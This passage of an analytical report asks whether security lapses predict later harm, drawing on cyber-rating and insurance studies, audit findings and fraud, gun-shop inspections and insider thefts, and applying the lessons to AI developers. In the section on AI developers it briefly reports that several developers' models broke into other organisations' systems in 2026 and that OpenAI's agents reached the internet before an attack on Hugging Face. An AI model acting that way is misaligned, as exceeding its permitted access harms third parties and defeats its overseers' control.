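Yet when Liu and colleagues gave the program only one group at a time, misconfiguration produced the worst forecasts, worse even than size. This is compatible with the first ranking, which measures what a group adds when the others are already available. Similarly, a broken lock is a poor guide to which pharmacies will be burgled if burglars never visit most of them, but it helps a great deal once you know which ones they visit.

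The statistics about bad periods gave the best forecasts when used alone. Among these, the length and frequency of the bad periods contributed about twice as much as the number of machines involved. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reflects how quickly staff clean up after a problem, and that people and procedures change more slowly than the threats they face. If so, an auditor may learn more from how long a company takes to fix its faults than from how many it has on the day of the visit.

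### Ratings and insurance claims

Bitsight rates companies' security from the outside. *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares these ratings with insurance records for clients that had bought cyber cover through the broker. Marsh McLennan counted an incident when a malicious attack, such as ransomware or a data breach, led a client to notify its insurer or make a claim.

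The study covered about 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021. Some appeared in more than one year, so the data contain almost 16,000 company-years. The incident rate was 2.35% a year, or roughly 375 incidents. Marsh McLennan used each company's rating from the start of each year, so the rating came before the incident.

| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Relative risk of an incident that year |
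| --- | --- |
| 750 or more | 1 (baseline) |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

This is the most useful result on whether lapses predict harm, because it uses dated ratings, real losses and thousands of companies. The risk hardly changes between the top two bands, then rises steeply below 650. Ratings therefore seem more useful for identifying badly run companies than for ranking well-run ones.

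Even in the lowest band, at least about 89% of companies would have had no incident in a given year. The best-rated companies must have had an incident rate below the 2.35% average, and the lowest band's rate was 4.8 times theirs, which puts it below about 11%.

Both firms had a commercial interest in finding a strong link, since Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan arranges cyber insurance. In their paper, they advise companies to focus on Bitsight's scores when negotiating with insurers. Marsh McLennan did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to the claims data, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't easily check the analysis.

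The ratings also combine many separate grades, such as how quickly a company installs security updates. Thirteen of these grades had a statistically significant link with incidents. For some of them, the risk fell in places as the grade got worse. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance and often averaged neighbouring grades in its main results. The explanation may well be right, but the averaging makes the relationship look smoother than it is in the raw figures.

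Bitsight planned to use the study when it next revised its rating formula. That is sensible, but the same claims then can't serve as an independent test of the new formula.

### Did size or industry produce the link?

Marsh McLennan does not describe adjusting for company size or industry. It compared each score with incidents separately, so size could confound the result if large companies had both worse ratings and more claims. Liu and colleagues included size but not industry.

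A company's size and industry probably both affect its cyber risk. Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023) reports that larger companies face a higher risk of security events, and that finance, healthcare and technology companies have a relatively high risk of financial losses. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that a company's revenue was the best predictor of whether it would make a claim, according to Woods and Seymour's review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* In the Israeli survey that Gandal and colleagues analysed, more than 80% of large, high-revenue firms that were in risky industries and had a significant internet presence had to handle an attack within a year, compared with 20% of small firms with low revenue and little internet presence.

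That is a ratio of about 4, which we can use to estimate how much of Marsh McLennan's result could be due to company size. Suppose large companies have four times as many claims as small ones, and the rating makes no difference. If 60% of the companies in a low band are large and 30% of those in the top band are, the relative risk will be about 1.5, so size alone could plausibly produce the figure for the 650–700 band. For size alone to produce the figure of 3.2, about 73% of the companies in that band would have to be large and none of those in the top band. No mix of sizes could produce 4.8, because a band of only large companies would have four times the risk of a band of only small ones.

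So the lowest ratings probably carry information beyond company size, though this argument is rough. The ratio of 4 comes from a survey that counted attacks that firms fended off, and the ratio for insurance claims could be higher. Industry could also add to the effect of size. But if large companies tend to have better ratings because they can afford larger security teams, the true effect of poor security would be stronger than the table suggests.

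Insurers' choices about whom to cover could also weaken the measured link. According to Marsh McLennan's paper, insurers that use Bitsight's data write more than half of all cyber insurance by premium. If they turned away the riskiest low-rated companies, those companies' breaches would be missing from the data.

### From a warning to a victim

A program that catches 90% of victims and wrongly flags 10% of other companies would be right about far fewer than 90% of the companies it flags, because most companies have no incident.

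The example below applies the 90% and 10% figures from Liu and colleagues to 20,000 companies, using Marsh McLennan's yearly incident rate of 2.35%. The two studies cover different organisations, years and kinds of incident, so the example is an illustration, not an estimate of how well any real product works.

| | Victims | Not victims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 423 | 1,953 | 2,376 |
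| Not flagged | 47 | 17,577 | 17,624 |
| Total | 470 | 19,530 | 20,000 |

Of the 2,376 flagged companies, 423 (about 18%) become victims, and the rest are false alarms. With the stricter setting, which catches 88% of victims and wrongly flags 4% of non-victims, the share of flagged companies that become victims rises to about 35%. Reducing false alarms raises this share more than catching the last few victims would, because non-victims far outnumber victims.

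Only 0.27% of unflagged companies become victims, so a flagged company is about 67 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. An insurer could therefore charge flagged companies more and do well on average, but a regulator that fined every flagged company for its expected breach would be wrong about four times out of five.

That 67 is a reason for doubt, because Marsh McLennan used broadly similar outside scans and found a relative risk of only 4.8 between its worst-rated and best-rated clients. Part of the gap may exist because Liu and colleagues trained their program specifically to forecast incidents, but much of it probably comes from the comparison with random networks. Among companies that all buy cyber insurance, a forecaster would probably do worse than 90% and 10%, and fewer than 18% of flagged companies would become victims.

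The problem gets worse for rarer events. Liu and colleagues' data included a little over 1,000 incidents among about 2.9 million networks. If their program had scored every network at the 10% false-alarm setting, it would have flagged about 290,000, and only about one in 280 of these would have had a recorded incident.

### Which lapses predict which harms

The best warning sign depends on the type of incident. In the forecasts by Liu and colleagues, invalid certificates accounted for nearly half of the importance of misconfiguration. They think this is because most of the incidents they studied were breaches of web pages, and a company that neglects its certificates probably neglects its website too. Certificates had a much weaker link with incidents in the insurance data from Marsh McLennan, although Bitsight had found a stronger one with ransomware. The best predictor in the Marsh McLennan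 data was how quickly companies installed security updates.

Slow updating is the most consistent warning sign across studies. It ranked second among the warning signs in a separate Marsh study that used ratings from another company, SecurityScorecard. Woods and Seymour report that the insurer Coalition found customers with software their makers no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. A single unfixed critical flaw was associated with a 33% higher likelihood of a claim.

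A Microsoft study found that multi-factor login reduced the risk of someone breaking into an account by 99%. But in Marsh's comparison of eleven measures at whole organisations, it was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, so that attackers can use the accounts without it. Marsh's large clients may also face more skilled attackers. A tick next to "multi-factor login" is therefore weak evidence for an auditor unless someone has checked which accounts have it.

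Reviewers have disagreed about how much this evidence shows. In 2021 Woods and Böhme concluded that it was not yet possible to say which security measures reduce harm. But they found that security explained more of the differences in break-ins when studies measured it with several indicators. This fits the finding that misconfiguration was a poor predictor alone but useful when combined with other features.

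Three years later, Woods and Seymour did rank the measures, putting reducing the number of exposed systems first and fast updating second. The main change was that they included industry reports, which made up 11 of their 18 studies. Industry has much better data on losses than academics do, but many of these reports come from companies that sell insurance or security products, so the more confident ranking relies heavily on authors with a commercial interest. Woods and Seymour also excluded studies from before 2017, because ransomware had since changed the threat, so their ranking does not draw on Liu and colleagues.

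### When more security goes with more incidents

In the Israeli survey, more precautions were associated with more incidents until Gandal and colleagues accounted for which firms had followed the government's directive.

| Share of firms that had to handle an attack | Followed the directive in full | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had all six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

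In both columns, firms with all six precautions had more attacks. But among these firms, those that had followed the directive had far fewer attacks than those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues think the firms that followed it were more likely to have had their precautions in place before the survey year, and so before the attacks.

The true benefit could be larger than the study's estimate for two reasons. Some firms may have followed the directive because of an earlier attack. Also, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), an earlier version of the study, points out that firms that spend little on security may not notice attacks.

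The survey couldn't show when firms had added their precautions, but a newer study could. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that wasn't on the list of victims. It compared the security products the two groups had in 2018 and 2022.

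| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security products | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
| Categories of product, out of 12 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 4.31 | 3.59 |

Before the attacks, the groups were almost the same. Afterwards both had more products, but the victims had added more categories. The attacks seem to have led to the purchases. A researcher with only the 2022 figures, in which victims covered 20% more categories than the others, might conclude instead that buying security products attracts ransomware.

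Once Hajizada and colleagues had matched organisations by size and industry, the range of products an organisation owned in the 2018 data did not predict whether it would suffer an attack. This may be because a product helps only if someone sets it up properly and keeps it updated, which a list of purchases can't show. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate difference, such as victims having covered about 30% fewer product categories before the attacks.

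The same problem with timing appears in research on hospitals. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which American hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. In another, Kwon and Johnson separated investments made before a breach from those made after, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to be breached later.

A count of an AI developer's current controls could therefore be misleading. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added a second layer of network controls to its riskiest tests. A researcher who compared developers' controls at the end of 2026 with their incidents that year might find that the developer with the most controls had suffered the worst attack.

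### What carries over to AI developers

The general finding probably carries over to AI developers, so those that leave known faults unfixed are likely to have more break-ins through them. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI through forum software that was partly out of date, the kind of fault an outside scan can often find. Response times may matter too. By analogy with the bad periods that Liu and colleagues measured, the seven weeks between OpenAI's agents first reaching the internet and the attack on Hugging Face may be a more useful warning than the original gap.

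Most of the harms that matter at AI developers are harder to see from outside. Woods and Seymour note that network scans cover only internet-facing systems, such as web and mail servers. A scan can't show who may read the model weights, which Slack channels are open to all staff, or whether a test environment can reach the internet through a package service. For example, Linwei Ding's uploads from Google would not have changed any of the five misconfigurations in the 2015 study.

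The incident data also leave out insiders. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded misuse by staff, and Marsh McLennan counted only malicious attacks that led to an insurance notification or claim. Neither study covers customers who misuse a company's product, because an ordinary company's customers can't use its product to write scam letters or attack other companies. A high rating is therefore not evidence that a developer controls its staff or users well.

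State-backed spying is another gap in the evidence. Liu and colleagues say they do not aim to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, and only 16 of the roughly 700 incidents they used from their largest database were classed as cyber-espionage. Measures that stop ordinary criminals may also work less well against attackers who have chosen a particular target. In a Google study that Woods and Seymour describe, login checks that used the owner's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but 76% of targeted ones. An organisation that faces mostly targeted attacks would get less protection from the same measure, and its rating would be a poorer guide to its risk.

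It can also be unclear whose security a scan measures. When a victim's website ran on a hosting company's computers, Liu and colleagues had to assess the hosting company's whole network, which might include many other customers. AI developers rent much of their computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a scan of the machines that run a developer's models might mostly measure how well the cloud company secures them.

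The leading developers may also be too similar for ratings to separate them. If they all score above 700, as large technology companies plausibly might, the relevant relative risk in Marsh McLennan's table is 1.1. At the table's incident rate, a researcher would need nearly 70,000 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and five developers provide only five company-years each year.

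Base rates also differ, with some higher and others lower. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. If 80% of developers had such an incident in a year, a warning sign that flagged 90% of those developers and 10% of the rest would be right about 97% of the developers it flagged. Flagging every developer would be right about 80% of them. No theft of weights has been confirmed at a leading developer, so even an excellent warning sign for theft might produce only false alarms for years.

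Ratings have an advantage over most evidence about AI developers because they are dated. Bitsight collects its data continuously and without the companies' help. If it has kept ratings for the leading developers, someone could look up each developer's score on 1 January 2026, before the year's incidents raised suspicion. That would avoid the hindsight that affects staff warnings and investigations after a break-in. It would show only whether faults visible from outside came before the harm, but it would be easy to check, and nobody seems to have published the result.

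## Audit findings, inspections and later wrongdoing

Auditors can examine how well a company controls its own staff, which internet scans can't show. Since 2004 the larger companies on US stock markets have needed an auditor's opinion on their internal controls every year, and researchers have compared these opinions with frauds that came to light later. This is the closest statistical parallel to insider harm at an AI developer, because the culprits are usually senior people abusing access that the company gave them. Companies with a reported weakness were roughly two to three times as likely to have a fraud exposed within three years, though the great majority of them had none. The same opinions don't seem to predict security breaches.

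### What auditors report

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under its section 404, managers assess the controls that keep the company's accounts accurate, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement in the accounts will go unnoticed. For example, one employee might be able to add a new supplier to the system and also approve payments to it. A single material weakness is enough for the auditor to declare the controls ineffective.

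People disagreed from the start about how much anyone could learn about fraud from such reports. Controls mainly restrain ordinary staff, and a chief executive can often override them. Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, argued in 2006 that controls do little when executives collude.

### Weaknesses and later fraud

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested whether such weaknesses are linked to fraud, using auditors' opinions for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors had reported a material weakness in 1,488 of the 14,093 company-years in the sample (about 11%). The researchers counted settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions as fraud if they alleged deliberate misreporting. They found 127 cases, 115 of which named the chief executive or chief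 financial officer.

Auditors often report a weakness only after a fraud has come out. According to research that Donelson and colleagues cite, companies disclosed weaknesses after 88% of fraudulent restatements (corrections to accounts that someone had falsified). To exclude such cases, Donelson and colleagues counted a fraud only if it became public between seven days and three years after the company filed the auditor's opinion. The average gap was 526 days.

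They then paired each company-year that had a weakness with one that didn't but looked equally likely to, based on size, recent losses, sales growth, mergers, bankruptcy risk and several other features. Fraud came to light after 2.49% of the 1,406 company-years with a weakness and 0.92% of the 1,406 without, a relative risk of 2.7. These percentages correspond to only 35 and 13 cases, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5.

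A second analysis used the whole sample and adjusted for the same features. A weakness raised the chance of a later fraud disclosure by 1.24 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.60% across all company-years. Announcing the research, the American Accounting Association (2017) put the increase at 80% or 90%. That is a ratio of 1.8 or 1.9, well below the 2.7 from the matched pairs.

Either way, the absolute risk is low, since about 97.5% of the matched company-years with a weakness had no fraud exposed in the next three years. Most of the frauds, 91 of 127, were at companies whose auditors had found nothing seriously wrong, and the other 36 came after a reported weakness.

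### Opportunity or careless managers

Donelson and colleagues considered two main explanations, which resemble two of the explanations for AI developers. Weak controls may give managers the opportunity to commit fraud, or they may be a sign of managers who don't care much about honest reporting and would commit fraud anyway.

Weaknesses that affect the whole company, such as an understaffed internal audit team or accountants without enough training, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to a single process didn't. Most managers also didn't seem to be exploiting the particular gap the auditor found, since that should put the fraud in the same part of the accounts as the weakness. Of the 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five fit that pattern.

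To test the other explanation, Donelson and colleagues looked at wrongdoing that needs no gap in the accounts, such as hiding bad news from investors, and at frauds that began after the year of the weakness. Dishonest managers should be more likely to commit both, but the auditors' reports predicted neither. The researchers concluded that company-wide weaknesses create a general opportunity for fraud.

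That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because their list of company-wide weaknesses includes doubts about senior managers' competence or reliability, and ethical problems among staff. When they tested each kind of weakness separately, only ethical or compliance problems and weaknesses concerning dealings with foreign, related or subsidiary companies had a statistically significant link with fraud. An auditor who reports an ethical problem is describing the people as well as the controls, so this evidence can't cleanly separate opportunity from bad management.

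Fixing a weakness didn't clearly help either. Companies with a weakness two years in a row had no significantly higher risk than those with a weakness only in the first year. Of the 35 frauds that followed a weakness in the matched pairs, at least 18 were revealed after the company had received a clean opinion. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may do enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the underlying problem. The fix may also have come too late, after the fraud had already begun.

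The auditor recorded the weakness before anyone outside knew about the fraud, but often after the fraud had started. The reports didn't predict frauds that began later, so they are better evidence of harm in progress than of harm to come. Similarly, an audit at an AI developer might find poor access controls while an engineer was already copying files. That would be a good reason to search the logs at once, but it wouldn't show that the poor controls had tempted the engineer.

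### Did the reports only help people find fraud?

A published weakness might attract lawyers and regulators, who then uncover a fraud they would otherwise have missed. The fraud rate at these companies would look higher even if their managers were no more dishonest than others.

Donelson and colleagues read the first legal complaint or enforcement document in each of the 36 cases with an earlier weakness. Only three of these documents mentioned the weakness, and the result held when those three cases were excluded. The link also remained after they adjusted for unusually high audit fees in the following year, a rough measure of extra checking by the auditor.

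The third check used a score that estimates the risk of misreporting from the accounts themselves, for instance from unusual sales growth, so it doesn't depend on anyone discovering a fraud. The average score was 1.41 for companies with a weakness and 0.60 for their matches. This supports the link, but weak controls also lead to honest mistakes, which can make accounts look odd too. Detection bias may explain some of the link, but probably not all of it.

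Weaknesses that auditors miss bias the result the other way. Calvin (2017) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors miss most material weaknesses. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 companies have a material weakness, and auditors identify 1,000 of those companies. Suppose also that fraud is exposed at 3% of companies with a weakness and 1% of the others. The 9,000 companies with clean opinions then include 2,000 with a hidden weakness, and have 60 + 70 = 130 exposed frauds, a rate of 1.4%. The measured relative risk would be about 2.1, although the true one is 3.

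Not every study has found a link. Donelson and colleagues cite a 2010 report by COSO, a group of accounting bodies, which looked at a small sample and found that negative opinions on companies' controls only pointed to problems the companies had already announced.

### Insiders' share trading

Managers can also profit from weak controls by trading their own company's shares. If the accounts are unreliable, managers know more about the company's real condition than investors do. An officer who sells $1 million of shares before they fall 20 percentage points more than shares in similar companies has avoided a loss of $200,000.

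Skaife, Veenman and Wangerin (2012), in *Internal control over financial reporting and managerial rent extraction*, measured officers' trading profits at 4,505 companies between 2004 and 2008, counting both such avoided losses and gains on purchases. Average profits were $273,390 in company-years with a material weakness and $51,263 in the rest. The difference came from sales rather than purchases, and it remained after they adjusted for company size, past losses, share-price swings and other features.

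The median was zero in both groups, so officers at a company with a weakness made nothing extra in a typical year. Large profits are rare in general. In *Perks or Peanuts*, a study of the dollar profits from insider trading, the median insider made $464 a year more than expected. Profitable trading can also be legal, and Skaife and colleagues left fraudulent insider trading to later research.

In the same study, officers were already making extra profits in the years before the auditor reported a weakness, so at least part of the harm came before the recorded lapse. After companies fixed their weaknesses, officers' profits no longer differed significantly from those at companies whose controls had always been effective.

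The improvement after companies fixed their controls may be partly due to changes in management, which weakens the evidence that the repairs themselves helped. Skaife and colleagues found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more likely to leave when controls were ineffective, and more likely still when they had made larger profits from selling shares.

Two other explanations do not easily account for the insiders' profits in earlier years. Share prices tend to fall when a company reveals a weakness, which would make sales before the disclosure look well timed. Arif and colleagues also point out that an audit itself creates private information about weaknesses, which insiders could use before the public learns of it.

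The largest profits came with what auditors call a weak "tone at the top", meaning that senior managers ignore rules or behave unethically. Profits averaged just over $1 million in these 125 company-years, compared with about $204,000 for other weaknesses. Skaife and colleagues treat this category, which uses two codes for managers' reliability and ethics, as a sign of managers' character. Donelson and colleagues interpreted the same two codes in the opposite way, counting them as company-wide opportunities for fraud.

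Both studies also measure harm indirectly. *When Does Internal Control over Financial Reporting Curb Resource Extraction*, a later study of Chinese companies, calls trading profits and enforcement actions indirect proxies for what managers take from a company. Enforcement depends on someone catching the fraud, and trading profits partly reflect luck.

### The same reports and security breaches

Companies with good financial controls might also control their computer systems well, since both require deciding who may do what and checking that people comply. In *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, Westland (2018) compared companies' reports on financial controls with publicly reported breaches from 2005 to 2015. There were 213 breaches, at 184 (about 5%) of the 3,398 listed companies studied. Westland cites estimates that companies publicly report only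 3% to 30% of breaches, so the true share of companies breached is probably much higher.

Westland's abstract says that auditors had judged controls ineffective in 100% of payment-card breaches and around 33% of breaches by insiders, but these percentages closely match coefficients in the statistical model (−0.995 and −0.321), which aren't shares of breaches. Only the card result is statistically significant, and the full collection of 388 breaches included just 12 card breaches. The insider result has a p-value of 0.67, so the data provide no real evidence of a link between ineffective controls and insider breaches.

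This part of the analysis also included only companies that had suffered a breach, so it could show whether a bad opinion was associated with one kind of breach rather than another, but not whether companies with weak controls were breached more often.

The more relevant test for that compares companies with and without a breach. Auditors' opinions and managers' own reports on controls hardly differed between the two groups. This null result is not very precise, since a gap of about two percentage points in either direction would fit the data. If 4% of companies without a breach and 6% of companies with one had ineffective controls, the relative risk would be about 1.5, and the test could easily have missed an effect of that size.

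In the abstract, Westland also estimates that a bad audit opinion is associated with about 8.5% more frequent breaches. But in the model's results table, effective controls are associated with about 175 fewer days between breaches, which means more frequent breaches. The effect isn't statistically significant and the model explains less than 1% of the variation, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim or the opposite claim that good controls cause breaches. Westland's test of whether weak controls came before or after breaches was inconclusive.

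The mostly null result makes sense because auditors under section 404 check the accounts. They might examine who can approve a payment but not who can download a customer database. An auditor's finding probably best predicts the kind of harm the auditor was looking for. A clean opinion on an AI developer's accounts would be little evidence of who can read its model weights.

Companies with more employees had more breaches by insiders in particular, as we would expect if each employee carries some risk.

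### Gun dealers and targeted inspections

Auditors examine every larger listed company each year, but gun-shop inspectors visit only some shops and may choose one because its guns keep turning up in crimes. Choosing shops this way creates a bias that company audits largely avoid.

Licensed gun dealers in the US must record every gun they acquire and sell. An inspector from ATF, the federal firearms agency, can compare these records with the guns in the shop. A gun that is neither in the shop nor recorded as sold is missing, perhaps because of theft, a clerical mistake or a secret sale. When police recover a gun, ATF can use its serial number to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer and the first buyer. A trace doesn't prove that the dealer did anything wrong, because the buyer may have resold the gun or had it stolen.

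A small share of dealers accounts for most traced guns, but those dealers may simply sell more guns. More sales also mean more records and more chances for a clerical mistake, so dealers with more violations would tend to have more traced guns even if careful record-keeping had no effect on crime. As with customers' exposed keys, a fair comparison would use rates: mistakes per record and traced guns per gun sold.

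Targeted inspections can create a link between recorded violations and traced guns, even among shops of the same size. In this invented example, 30% of the shops to which police have traced many guns have violations, as do 30% of the other shops. Inspectors visit 80% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| Shops | Many traced guns | Few traced guns | Share with many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
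| Inspected, violation found | 24 | 27 | 47% |
| Inspected, no violation | 56 | 63 | 47% |
| Not inspected | 20 | 810 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A researcher might treat every shop without a recorded violation as clean. Among those 949 shops, 76 (8%) have many traced guns, compared with 47% of the shops with a recorded violation. The relative risk would appear to be almost 6, although violations make no difference in this example.

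Comparing only the inspected shops gives the correct ratio of 1, but it exaggerates the absolute risk, since 47% of inspected shops have many traced guns and only 10% of all shops do. The ratio would also be wrong if inspectors responded to complaints about poor records as well as to traces. Shops with good records would then usually be inspected because of their traced guns, while shops with poor records might be inspected because of a complaint, so poor records could appear to lower the risk of having many traced guns.

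The order of events is wrong in this example too, because the traces came before the inspection. To test prediction, a researcher would inspect shops at random and then count traces only for guns sold after the inspection. The figures are invented, so they aren't evidence of whether real violations predict traced guns, but they show why a list of violations at suspicious shops wouldn't settle the question. For the same reason, the lapses that came to light at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack don't settle whether lapses predict misuse.

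### What AI developers lack

Company auditors work to a common standard, so a "material weakness" is supposed to mean much the same at a bank as at a supermarket, though Westland cites evidence that the four largest audit firms concentrate on somewhat different parts of the accounts. AI developers have no standard as uniform. One might report a shared login as a serious lapse while another considers it normal practice, so a count of reported lapses would partly measure how strictly each developer judges itself.

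Larger listed companies also can't refuse the audit. Self-reports are a poor substitute for it. According to earlier research that Westland cites, about 90% of companies whose auditors judged their controls ineffective had themselves reported effective controls for the same period. Assessments of AI developers are mostly voluntary, despite proposals for regular independent audits. If only careful developers volunteer, the published findings will leave out the developers most likely to have serious lapses.

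Compulsory audits don't guarantee a stable measure either. The share of companies with a material weakness in Skaife and colleagues' sample fell from 17.3% in 2004 to 3.2% in 2008. Companies may have improved their controls or become better at persuading auditors. The results of a new audit scheme for AI developers could become similarly hard to interpret within a few years.

A large population is the hardest condition to meet. Donelson and colleagues needed more than 14,000 company-years to find 127 frauds. If five AI developers all had serious weaknesses, and each faced the same 2.49% risk over three years, we would expect about one case every 24 years.

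## Thefts from nuclear, biological and classified facilities

Employees of nuclear plants, germ laboratories and intelligence units, like those of AI developers, can carry off something dangerous in a pocket or copy it. According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Such thefts are too rare to study statistically, as researchers have done with company accounts, so most of the evidence comes from investigations of single cases. In three of the best-known cases, staff had ample opportunity to do harm, but there is no sign that anyone recorded the problem before the harm began.

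### Uranium from the Luch institute

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is suitable for nuclear weapons. His job was to weigh the uranium and account for it.

Processing uranium always loses a little in spills and waste, and Luch allowed for losses of about 3%. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong, Smirnov explained that a careful worker lost less than this and could keep about 1% a month for himself. He took 1,538 grams in about three and a half months, or about 440 grams a month. If that was 1%, he handled about 44 kilograms a month, and the rules would have allowed a loss of 1.3 kilograms. The books therefore balanced, and because the lapse was in rules that allowed losses large enough to hide the theft, an auditor who checked whether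 Luch was following them might have found nothing wrong.

Smirnov waited until his colleagues went out to smoke, filled a small glass vial with uranium, and took it home, where he kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. Hobbs and Moran (2015) estimate in *Insider Threats* that he did this 25 to 30 times. Luch let him work alone with the uranium and had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched his bag.

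That October, Smirnov ran into some neighbours at the railway station. Police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries and arrested the whole group. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says that they suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In both accounts the police were looking for something else, and Luch hadn't noticed that any uranium was missing.

The earliest public record of the gaps at Luch seems to be a 1994 review. Mytsykov (1995), an aide to Russia's chief prosecutor, says in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* that one of Luch's stores still lacked standard accounting for uranium, even at the final stage of processing, and kept the finished product in unmarked containers. Because the review came two years after the theft, it can't show that anyone could have predicted the theft. It does suggest that the theft hadn't prompted Luch to fix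 its uranium accounting.

Camp argues in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that a rule against working alone, better physical security and a stronger security culture would probably have exposed or prevented Smirnov's theft. Even a poor detector might have caught him, because he had to pass the exit so often. Bunn and Sagan describe a test in which an expert carried a radioactive sample through a commercial detector unnoticed three times out of five. If Smirnov had faced the same odds independently on each trip, his chance of making 25 trips unnoticed would have been about three in a million. A thief who needed only one trip would have a 60% chance, which is the more worrying figure for an AI developer whose weights could be copied in one go.

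In practice, the risk of getting caught isn't independent from one trip to the next, because insiders learn when a control is off. Bunn visited a Russian institute that had two detectors in a row outside its uranium store. Every Thursday, fumes from the building next door set off the more sensitive one, so staff switched it off. An insider planning a theft would have known to do it on a Thursday.

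The loose accounting doesn't explain why Smirnov stole when he did. He said that he wanted a new fridge and stove, and that nobody at the plant would have thought of stealing before 1992, when inflation ate up their wages. If the 3% allowance was older than the economic crisis, it may have been harmless for years until staff had a reason to exploit it. The crisis also weakened security, as guards at nuclear weapons facilities went unpaid for months. The crisis is therefore a possible confounder, since it might have caused both more lapses and more thefts at Russian plants in those years.

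### Anthrax and the stock check at Fort Detrick

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The attacks killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

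Part of the case against Ivins was genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask in his custody. The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review this evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains that the council's committee agreed the FBI had identified the right strain of anthrax but found that science alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said the evidence supported a link to the flask but didn't prove it, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as door records of Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, so the committee's findings don't clear him. But no court tested the case against him, so a list of insider attacks should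 mark this one as probable.

In February 2009 the laboratory suspended most of its research to count its stocks, after a spot check of some virus samples the month before, the magazine Discover reported. The count found more than 9,200 vials that weren't in the records, an excess of 13%, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. Researchers had left most of them in freezers when they retired or moved on, and some dated from the Korean War.

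According to FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*, laboratory officials had checked only that each item in the database existed. The Army wanted them to start from the freezers and check that each item had an entry. If a vial was never entered in the database, the first method won't reveal that it is missing. A developer that checks only its known copies of a model's weights would likewise miss a forgotten backup.

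The stock check that found the 9,200 vials came more than seven years after the letters, so it can't show that incomplete records predicted the attacks. The age of some samples shows that the records were already incomplete in 2001, but nobody seems to have written this down at the time. We also don't know how many forgotten vials other old laboratories had.

The vials may also be the wrong lapse to focus on. The flask that the FBI identified was a known stock. Anthrax bacteria multiply, so a researcher could take a drop and grow more, and a count of the containers would not reveal it. A rule against working alone might have stopped a researcher from preparing the spores, whereas the door records only helped investigators afterwards.

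Bunn and Sagan add that the sender probably didn't mean to kill anyone. They think Ivins wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, and therefore in his vaccine work. Screening staff for sympathy with terrorists would have missed him.

### Jack Teixeira and the warnings

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. He shared hundreds of pages of secret material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord. In 2024 he pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

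His work gave him a legitimate reason to use a top-secret network but not to read the intelligence on it. He began sharing material in early 2022. That September, colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors told him to stop digging into intelligence. In January 2023 a sergeant again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. The FBI arrested him in April, after the documents had spread to larger sites and reporters had noticed them.

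The Air Force inspector general's 2023 report found that some members of the unit knew of as many as four such incidents. A few had a fairly full picture and deliberately withheld details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general found no evidence that supervisors knew about the leaks themselves. The report also criticised the night shift, when staff could spend hours alone and print classified documents without anyone checking.

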